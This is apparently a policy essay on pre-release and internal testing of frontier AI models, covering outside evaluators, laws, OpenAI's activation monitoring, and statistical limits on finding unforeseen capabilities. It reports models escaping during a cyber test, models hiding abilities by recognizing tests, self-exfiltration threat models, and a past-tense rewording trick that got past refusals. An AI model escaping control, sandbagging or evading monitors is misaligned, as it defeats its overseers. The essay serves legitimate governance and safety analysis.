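Companies use new models internally before they release them, so testing just before release can come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this objection in January 2025. Crash tests work for cars because the main danger is to the people who buy and use them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, and METR described three ways this could happen:

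- Someone steals the model. A company can end most other risks by no longer using a model, but thieves can still take the weights for as long as they exist.
- Employees misuse the model, perhaps in secret.
- The model pursues goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company. This could happen even during training.

METR still thought tests before release were probably necessary. But it wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use at the latest. It also asked for better security and monitoring, and for more openness about unreleased models.

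The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 closely resembled METR's third case. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) also warns that risks now emerge during development.

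The models in this incident broke out during a test of their hacking skills, so testing earlier, as METR advises, would have meant running the same dangerous exercise earlier. A company needs a secure place to test before it can safely follow that advice.

Before the incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. In August, it extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and all tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Simple detectors check the model's internal activity as it writes each token, and more powerful programs investigate anything suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring uses extra computing power equal to about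 20 percent of what the monitored models use.

OpenAI also began to require models to pass an alignment test, which checks how a model tends to behave, before staff can use them. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only in some cases where a model might get around human oversight.

These measures did not prevent another lapse. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. By November it was running frontier training without live internet access and had introduced two reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and one before release. It also wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. annawang (2026) has proposed a minimum waiting period before internal use.

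Anthropic's Risk Reports also cover internal models that could pose significantly more risk than its public ones. Williams and Freund consider this a real improvement and know of no other company that explains its decisions about such models in a structured way. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has 30 days to update its risk assessment after it realizes that an internal model makes this necessary. Staff could therefore be using the model for weeks before the company finishes explaining in writing why that is safe.

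## Outside testers, the law, and the claim that testing is the most concrete step in AI governance

A company that tests its own model has a financial stake in the result, so it helps to have outsiders test it too. Four outside groups do much of this work. METR, which grew out of ARC's evaluations team, measures how much models can do on their own. Apollo Research checks whether models work against the people in charge of them. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023, describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department.

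Several other countries, including Japan, France and China, have formed similar institutes. But governments have mostly not built review systems for AI like those for new drugs or cars, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A drug regulator can keep a medicine off the market until the company hands over its trial data. AISI and CAISI have no comparable legal power over an unreleased model, and METR and Apollo are private groups, so all four test what the companies choose to give them.

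### Access, time, money and the right to publish

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was done under a fairly good arrangement for the time. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), and the model's raw written reasoning. It also gave METR a guide to setting up its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. Access had improved a great deal since 2023, when ARC did not have the final model to test.

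The right to publish was weaker, because METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post before it appeared. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, so readers know that OpenAI could have asked for changes, but not whether it did.

METR can avoid such terms when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download and test the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, and its 2025 test of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. So outsiders have the most freedom to test models that a company can no longer withdraw, and the least freedom to test the strongest models, which companies keep on their own servers.

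In July 2026, testers complained to Axios about short testing windows and limited access to the models. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers, and its usage cap means they can run out of allowance before they finish a large test, even if they have enough days. Tests run on a small budget can understate what a model can do. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports that AISI warned the same month that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

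Hard tests are also expensive to build. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, which was asked to make a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. The new version would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that he would have to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, buying 20 flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million.

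Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, traced most of these complaints to the fact that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". This dependence can affect testing even if nobody falsifies a result, because a tester who hopes to see the next model has a reason to accept four days instead of ten, or to leave out a sentence the company dislikes.

Sometimes outsiders find a problem but can't check the fix. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking, but AISI could not properly test the final setup. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. That is slightly too strong, since OpenAI also cited outside red teaming, though it had arranged this itself.

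OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help protect against blind spots. They do this best when the outsiders choose their own questions. In September 2026 the company published four areas it wants outside assessors to test and seven principles it wants them to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is sensible for security flaws because early publication would help attackers. OpenAI's choice of areas is harder to defend, because a company can't direct outsiders to a danger it hasn't thought of.

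### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. The argument for such access is that much of the danger depends on things a tester can't see through an ordinary connection to a finished model. Apollo Research gives the example of whether a company's monitoring covers every place where staff use the model.

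OpenAI announced its first four assessors on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It has a team of six for four months.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It expects to assess the monitoring systems as well.
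- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating, for six weeks from early December.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks, but Transluce accepts no fee. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on each request for further access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce can also say publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can take the matter to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, which also receives the full report.

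Apollo's terms are similar. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can't make Apollo remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. These terms give more freedom to publish than METR had in June, when OpenAI had to approve the whole post.

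The testers have far less access than employees do, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thought interviews mattered because employees "tell you what you're missing". If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

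Mowshowitz was glad the program existed, since nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but he saw it as a retreat from Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months earlier, had recommended continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months, though Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a broader one in early 2027.

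Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This restriction undercuts the purpose of the program. The main reason for putting outsiders inside the company was that dangers can arise before release, and the public will learn least about that period, though the board committee will see the findings.

The four assessments also focus on how models behave and whether safeguards work, so they don't provide an outside check on OpenAI's tests for biological or cyber ability. METR's part comes closest to searching for the unexpected, because METR sets its own priorities within the training run and can change its searches as it learns more.

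### Britain's pause and Washington's request

Outside testers can cause harm too. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organizations. Its *Incident Report* says the agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs the tests and the systems they run in. It made these changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre and resumed most testing at the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

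The first change involves a trade-off. AISI had given the agents internet access because attackers have it, so a test without it may underestimate what an attacker could do with a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on September 22, during the pause. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share them with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI.

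The administration had reversed the request by October 11, according to a Telegraph report cited in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December 1 AISI was again publishing results for new OpenAI models. The interruption was brief, but it shows that the arrangement is fragile, since one request from a foreign government was enough to keep Britain's testers from seeing two companies' new models before release.

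### What the laws require

Four laws deal directly with frontier models. They differ mainly in whether a company must test its models or only publish how it handles risk.

| Law | Main duties | From |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, including with adversarial tests. Assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents. | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
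| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework. Publish a summary of risk assessments with each new frontier model. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days. | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework. Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties to California's, plus a yearly independent audit. | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

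The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. California's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The EU can fine a company far more than California or New York can. Its maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. California's is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the California maximum is about 17 hours of sales, and 3 percent is about 11 days. For OpenAI or Google, the California maximum is a far smaller share of revenue.

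None of the three state laws specifies a test that a model has to pass. California's law requires a company to explain how it sets its thresholds, assesses its models and uses outside evaluators, and to do what it said. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach. Companies design their own risk management, since they have most of the technical knowledge, and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies get the power to check their claims.

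SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but doesn't specify what it has to promise. OpenAI would break the law if it published a framework under SB 53 and then ignored it, but it could lawfully weaken the framework as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is still better than a purely voluntary policy, because a company has to disclose publicly that it is dropping a commitment.

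Illinois's law is the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described and reported them honestly, but the company could pass even if it left some dangers off its list and so did not test for them.

### Does the EU code require a search for other dangers?

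The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how a company can meet its duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet those duties and show in some other way that it does.

The code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A signatory must also list other risks that could come from its model, considering broad types such as risks to public health, public security and fundamental rights. It then works out which of them are systemic, using what it knows about the model and similar models, along with outside information, including anything the EU's AI Office tells it.

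The code also requires companies to include open-ended testing in their model evaluations, with the aim of finding "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". This is probably the closest thing in current law to OpenAI's old "unknown unknowns" clause.

The code calls for open-ended testing to improve the company's understanding of a systemic risk, so the testing starts from a risk the company has already identified. The code doesn't specify how many hours or people are enough. Companies also send their detailed reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary, so outsiders can't easily see what the testing involved.

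OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary under the code, shows that the search for risks may change little. OpenAI says it identifies risks through structured processes, outside research and expert advice, and it lists the same four risk categories that the code names. OpenAI may have looked carefully and found nothing else that qualified, but the list would be the same if it hadn't looked. In its account of risk analysis, OpenAI describes testing the "specific threats and risk scenarios" from its threat modeling. It doesn't mention open-ended tests there, though it does use expert red teaming, which can be open-ended.

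SB 53 has no comparable requirement. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. The list covers a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control. The duty to assess catastrophic risk doesn't cover dangers outside that list, however severe.

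The EU also has the strongest rules on outside testing. Under them, at least on paper, such testing no longer depends entirely on a company's goodwill. Signatories have to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched properly and found nobody suitable. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself and demand access to it.

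### The American framework and the June export controls

The US federal government took a voluntary approach, then used compulsion ten days later. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a framework to test whether frontier models can carry out cyberattacks. Officials finished it by their August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework lets the government see leading models up to 30 days before release, and the order says it creates no licensing requirement.

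On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing in practice. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration was deciding which companies and agencies could use new frontier models, a choice developers had previously made themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

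Both descriptions can be accurate. A company may not need formal approval, but after June it knows that the government can take a model off the market, so it has a strong reason to agree to a "voluntary" test. Outsiders can't judge how good the tests are. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that in November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

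On September 29, Trump also published an accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It focuses on internal controls and independent audits, and its commitments are voluntary. In the headline of Duball's article, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, "morally binding" means that no court will enforce them.

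The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### Is testing the most concrete step?

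The claim that testing before release is the most concrete development in AI governance between 2023 and 2026 depends on what "concrete" means. Four marks seem reasonable:

- Published measurements: people outside the company can read results that could have come out differently.
- Changed decisions: somebody did something different because of it.
- Legal duties: a company breaks a law if it doesn't comply.
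- Outside checks: someone other than the company can find out whether it complied.

The table scores each measure 0 for little or nothing, 1 for a partial case and 2 for a strong one. The scores are judgments, as is the decision to weight the marks equally.

| Measure | Published measurements | Changed decisions | Legal duties | Outside checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
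| Export controls | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Incident reporting | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| International declarations | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Testing scores highest on measurement because anyone can read how many critical mistakes biologists made with Mythos Preview's help, or how often a model took over a simulated network. Testing has also changed decisions, including how Anthropic released Mythos Preview and how OpenAI trained and released Astra. Legal duties score only 1 because the EU requires tests while the American states mostly require disclosure. Outside checks score 1 because most still need the company's permission.

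Export controls on AI chips have more force. Since October 2022, the US has limited sales of advanced chips to China, and Nvidia designed slower chips to stay within the limits. Violators can go to prison. The government, not the seller, decides who gets a license. The rules set precise technical limits on chip performance, but these don't measure whether a model is dangerous, so the controls score 1 for measurements. A score of 0 would tie them with testing.

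The chip controls are somewhat weaker evidence against the claim, because they began before 2023 and aim mainly at competition with China. But the June 2026 action falls within the period and applied to models directly. It removed two of them from the market for 19 days. No published test result has led to the removal of a model already on sale.

Incident reporting has firm legal deadlines, as short as two days in the EU for the most serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But companies first have to notice an incident and decide that it counts, and the reports go mostly to governments. OpenAI and AISI paused work after incidents in 2026, but more because of the incidents themselves than because of any duty to report them.

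The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November 2026, contains little that is concrete. Six countries and ten companies agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Companies have acted on some declarations, though, and several published safety frameworks after promising to at the Seoul summit.

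The scores may make testing look better than it is, because the companies write and grade most of the tests. They choose the threat model, the passing mark and the people who interpret an unclear result. They can also change what follows from a result when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause and OpenAI did when it took persuasion off its list. By this argument, testing is concrete in that it produces real measurements, but however precise these are, the company decides what to do about them.

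The argument applies much more strongly to the decisions than to the measurements. Companies can rewrite a threshold, but they can't easily take back a published score, and outsiders used those scores to criticize the decisions on Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5. Companies have even less control over AISI's results, because AISI builds its own tests and publishes its own findings. Some decisions also went against the company's immediate interest, as when OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

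So testing is the most concrete step in AI governance if that means it has produced the most concrete evidence about what AI models can do. No other measure in the table provides comparable evidence, and several depend on it, because a government that wants to restrict dangerous models must first find out which ones are dangerous. But export controls have a better claim to be the most concrete constraint on companies. Outside the EU, a company can still meet most of its legal duties by publishing a framework it wrote itself and then following it.

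## Why tests cannot rule out capabilities nobody thought of

Pre-release tests produce concrete evidence because testers choose precise tasks, but that choice also limits what the evidence covers. The argument has five steps:

1. A test measures how well a model does a task that someone chose.
2. Testers choose the tasks from a list of dangers.
3. The list contains only dangers that people have imagined.
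4. A general-purpose model has abilities that nobody chose to give it.
5. Some dangerous abilities may therefore be missing from the list, and a clean result on every test gives no direct information about them.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Companies train a model on a vast amount of text, reward it for good results, and find out afterwards what it can do. If engineers built models one function at a time, they could tell from the design what abilities a model would have. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who called predicting a model's abilities before training "a fun guessing game". *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives examples of abilities that researchers have reported in language models without explicit training for them, including analogical and legal reasoning.

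The list of abilities that testers check for can differ from the abilities a model has, and good results on the list can't show by how much. This doesn't prove that any particular model has a dangerous ability missing from the list, because somebody may have thought to test for an ability even though nobody chose to create it.

Tests can sometimes find a capability nobody thought of. In open-ended red teaming, people explore a model without a set target and may come across something new. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a red team can also adapt its approach to the model it is testing, which a fixed benchmark can't do. Even a fixed test can reveal something by accident if someone reads the records and notices the model doing something the task didn't call for.

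Tests can never show that a model has no unforeseen dangerous capabilities. One success is enough to show that a model has a capability, but showing that it has none would take a complete search.

Testers cannot check every combination of even the skills they know about. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that abilities that look manageable separately can be dangerous together. For example, a model that can both recognize a test and deceive people could hide what it can do. With 100 known skills, there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Testing all of these would still cover only those 100 skills.

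Almost no kind of testing can rule out problems nobody thought of. No drug trial can show that a medicine has no unknown side effects, and regulators approve medicines anyway. So this limit is not a reason to give up on testing AI models, or even to stop releasing them. The risk depends on how many capabilities could be missing from the list testers check, how harmful they could be, and whether anyone would get a warning.

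### What has to be true for a clean result to be reassuring

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart set out the assumptions people make when they conclude from good test results that a model is safe. Some of these assumptions are about existing models, and others are about future ones, because companies also test for early signs of abilities that later models might have.

| Assumption | What breaks if it is false |
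|---|---|
| The threat models are complete. | The dangerous ability has no test, so the model passes. |
| The stand-in tasks are valid, so a model that fails them can't cause the real harm. | The model fails the test but can cause the harm another way. |
| Testers draw out the model's full ability. | The score is too low, and the company thinks the model is weaker than it is. |
| The dangerous ability can't arrive without the early signs. | Testers wait for a warning that never comes. |
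| The gap between the early signs and the danger is large enough. | The company discovers both at once, too late to prepare. |
| The company tracks everything that makes models more capable. | Better data or a new training method raises ability while the company watches only computing power. |
| Forecasts from the tests are accurate. | The model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready. |

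An unlisted ability makes the first assumption fail, but the second can fail in much the same way. Suppose a company wants to know whether a model could steal data from a hospital, and tests whether it can break into a well-protected server. The model fails, but it might still be able to call the help desk and persuade someone to reset a password. The company would then have listed the right danger but missed the relevant ability, because it hadn't thought of that route.

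Testers can miss the early signs of a dangerous ability if the gap between those signs and the ability is smaller than the gap between tests. In an invented example, a company tests its models each time it has increased training computation fourfold, so it tests at 8 units and again at 32. Early signs of a dangerous ability appear at 10 units, and the ability itself appears at 20. The first test finds nothing, and the second finds a model that is already dangerous. If the company had also tested at 16 units, it would have seen the early signs in time.

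More frequent testing helps only if early signs of a dangerous capability appear before the danger does. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a method for predicting how large that gap will be. The early signs and the danger might even appear together, if both depend on the same underlying skill.

As with elicitation, they are more optimistic about human misuse than about models acting on their own. Such a model might notice routes that no human would, and they see no feasible way to justify assuming that testers have covered those routes. This problem will probably grow, since Mythos Preview already finds software flaws that people had missed.

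Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make companies publish and justify these assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Development would stop if the justifications were inadequate. They believe many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well, so their rule would probably halt frontier development if a government adopted it now. Someone who finds that too strict could still support the requirement to publish, because outsiders would then know which assumptions a release depends on.

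Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about testing without proposing a halt. They write that testing before release "cannot anticipate all future failure modes", because people use general-purpose models in so many different ways. In one of their examples, researchers got past a model's trained refusals by rewording harmful requests, for instance by putting them in the past tense. This is a milder case than the argument describes, because the researchers found a new way around a safeguard rather than a new ability. But it shows that an unforeseen method can be simple even when the danger is well known.

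Bengio and colleagues also warn that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low. Problems often escape detection, particularly when the team has little access or money. The results depend on the team's instructions and on how many rounds of attack it tries.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how much a search has missed. Their best-known method is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Ecologists use it to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a species they haven't seen. The formula is:

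U ≈ s/n

Here n is the number of observations so far, and s is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. U is the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, which statisticians call the "missing mass". *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the missing mass as the total probability of everything absent from the sample.

The formula works because we can treat any observation we already have as if it were the next to arrive. It would be new only if its kind appeared exactly once among all the observations. If we do this with every observation in turn, the share that would have been new is s/n.

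Suppose testers hold 2,000 open-ended sessions with a model, record the main ability it shows in each, and find that 30 abilities appeared in exactly one session. The estimated share of future sessions that will show an ability the testers never saw is 30/2,000, or 1.5 percent. If people then use the model in 10 million sessions, about 150,000 of them should show such an ability. The number of new abilities could be far smaller, since the same one can appear in many sessions.

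The estimate is quite rough with so few sessions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for the maximum error, which holds whatever the mix of common and rare kinds. For 2,000 sessions, it guarantees with 95 percent confidence only that the estimate is within about 11 percentage points of the truth, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 13 percent. Guaranteeing an error of no more than one point would take about 257,000 sessions, far more than a few dozen experts could hold. The actual error will usually be much smaller than the guaranteed maximum.

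Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same formula to software bugs and want developers to use it when deciding whether a program is ready for release. On average the estimate is slightly too high, which is the safer direction. In a simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 observations, it averaged 29.3 percent, while the true figure averaged 27.7 percent. But the estimate was at least as high as the true figure in only 53 percent of the runs, so a company with a single estimate can't assume the true figure is no higher.

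#### When users differ from testers

The formula assumes that later sessions come from the same mix as the test sessions. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied the method to fuzzing, a software testing technique in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs into software to look for faults. After 100 hours of one test, the chance that the next input would reveal anything new was about 2 in 100 million. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that such a number measures what the fuzzing program is likely to find. People use software differently, so their chance of hitting an unknown bug could be much higher.

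The same thing can happen with AI models. Suppose that a share q of later sessions comes from people who use the model in ways the testers never tried, perhaps with their own software. Let V be the share of those sessions that show an ability the testers never saw. The overall share is then:

(1 − q) × U + q × V

The testers can estimate U, but their sessions contain no information about V. If q is 5 percent and U is 1.5 percent, the overall share could be anything from about 1.4 to 6.4 percent, or roughly 140,000 to 640,000 of the 10 million sessions. Even if the testers had seen every ability at least twice, so that their estimate of U was zero, up to 500,000 sessions could still show something new.

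Attackers are especially likely to differ from testers, because they look for uses the company didn't prepare for. They also share what they find, so an ability that appeared very rarely in testing could become common soon after release.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) shows that the way testers ask greatly affects how much of a language model's knowledge they find. Li, Xin and colleagues repeatedly asked nine models to list mathematical theorems and diseases. They checked the answers against reference sources, counted how often each correct item appeared, and used a refined Good-Turing method to estimate how many more each model would name if asked 100 times as often. GPT-4o named 702 theorems out of an estimated 1,189, and one of Meta's Llama models named 1,777 diseases out of an estimated 7,564. Across all the lists, the models named 19 to 100 percent of their estimated totals.

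Some of the totals are hard to believe as measures of knowledge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 120 theorems, and the method put its total at 201, while a much smaller Llama model got an estimate of 1,331. Claude could surely have answered questions about more than 201 theorems if someone had asked about particular ones. It probably gave less varied answers to the same request. Li and colleagues assume that later questions come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so their totals estimate what more of the same questions would bring out. Similarly, an open-ended search for dangerous abilities can show that the testers have stopped finding new ones with their current methods, but other people using other methods might still find many more.

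The estimate also ignores how serious each ability is. Most of the 150,000 sessions in the example might show something harmless, such as writing verse in an obscure meter. An ability that appears once in 10 million sessions adds almost nothing to the estimate, even if it could lead to deaths. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas acknowledge a similar problem with software, where their method gives a sign-in crash the same weight as a cosmetic fault that affects as many users.

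### Can only a few abilities cause severe harm?

One reply is that most of the unseen abilities don't matter. OpenAI begins its 2025 framework by saying it believes only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. There are far fewer ways to kill thousands of people than there are abilities a model may have, so a company can start from those outcomes and work backward to the abilities they would require, without having to imagine everything a model might do.

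This reply is right about most abilities, and it makes the problem much smaller. But if only one in 1,000 of the 150,000 sessions involved an ability that could contribute to severe harm, 150 sessions would remain, and even one might be too many.

Even if only a limited number of abilities are dangerous, testers may not know them all. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and its Preparedness Framework differ over harmful manipulation, as do Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's lists of dangerous abilities. These companies have similar models and access to many of the same experts. If working backward from the worst outcomes led to one obvious list, their lists would probably agree more closely.

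The reply also works better for broad categories than for the specific abilities within them. "Cyberattack" covers almost any harm done by breaking into computers, including by methods that nobody has invented, but a test has to use particular methods and targets. Even for this listed danger, OpenAI expects the worst cases to be hard to foresee. In its framework's reasons for the Critical cyber threshold, OpenAI writes that new kinds of cyber operation generally pose the most serious threat because they are "unpredictable and scarce".

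OpenAI can add a category when it learns about a new danger, but that may be too late, as Mowshowitz objected. Waiting may be acceptable if new dangers appear slowly and do little harm at first, but OpenAI designed the framework for harms that could be immediate or irreversible.

### Do abilities rise together?

Another reply is that testers don't need to name every danger, because a model that gains an unlisted ability will usually also get better at things they do test. If skills in biology, hacking and research rise together, a large improvement on the listed tests is a warning that untested abilities may have improved too.

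Some evidence supports this. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on the virology questions, the simulated company network and the unpublished machine learning problem, three quite different kinds of work. Anthropic's combined ability score would also make little sense if success on one benchmark were unrelated to success on the others.

But the pattern has exceptions. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on two tests of skills that could help a model avoid detection. Bengio and colleagues describe the abilities of leading models as "jagged", meaning a model can do very well on some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. Their examples of weak spots include counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors in a long task.

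Even a strong correlation leaves room for surprises when there are many abilities. Suppose that the correlation between a model's general score and each unlisted ability is 0.9, where 1 would mean that the score predicts the ability perfectly. Assume also that abilities follow the usual bell curve. The part of an ability that the general score can't predict then has a spread of:

√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44

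The unit is the standard deviation, a common measure of how much models differ from one another in that ability. For any one ability, a model has only about a 1 percent chance of being at least one standard deviation better than its general score predicts. But with 100 unlisted abilities, the chance of at least one such surprise is about 67 percent, if the surprises are independent. A company could therefore know quite accurately how capable its model is overall and still be badly wrong about one ability.

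Using benchmark scores in this way is also difficult because every known correlation comes from abilities that somebody thought to measure. Researchers tend to write benchmarks for skills that people already value and companies train for, so those skills may improve together more than other abilities do. Nobody can check whether the correlations also hold for abilities that no one has measured.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

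In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities are "emergent", meaning absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. A model would do no better than chance until it reached a certain size, and then improve sharply. Their examples included arithmetic with several digits, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026). Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues argued that a dangerous ability might appear just as suddenly as companies build larger models.

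In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the sudden jumps might be a "mirage" created by how researchers score the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the jumps appear when a test counts only completely correct answers. If researchers instead measure the probability the model gives to each piece of the correct answer, the improvement is smooth and predictable.

Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and has the same chance, p, of getting each digit right. The chance that it gets the whole number right is p^10.

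| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole number right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

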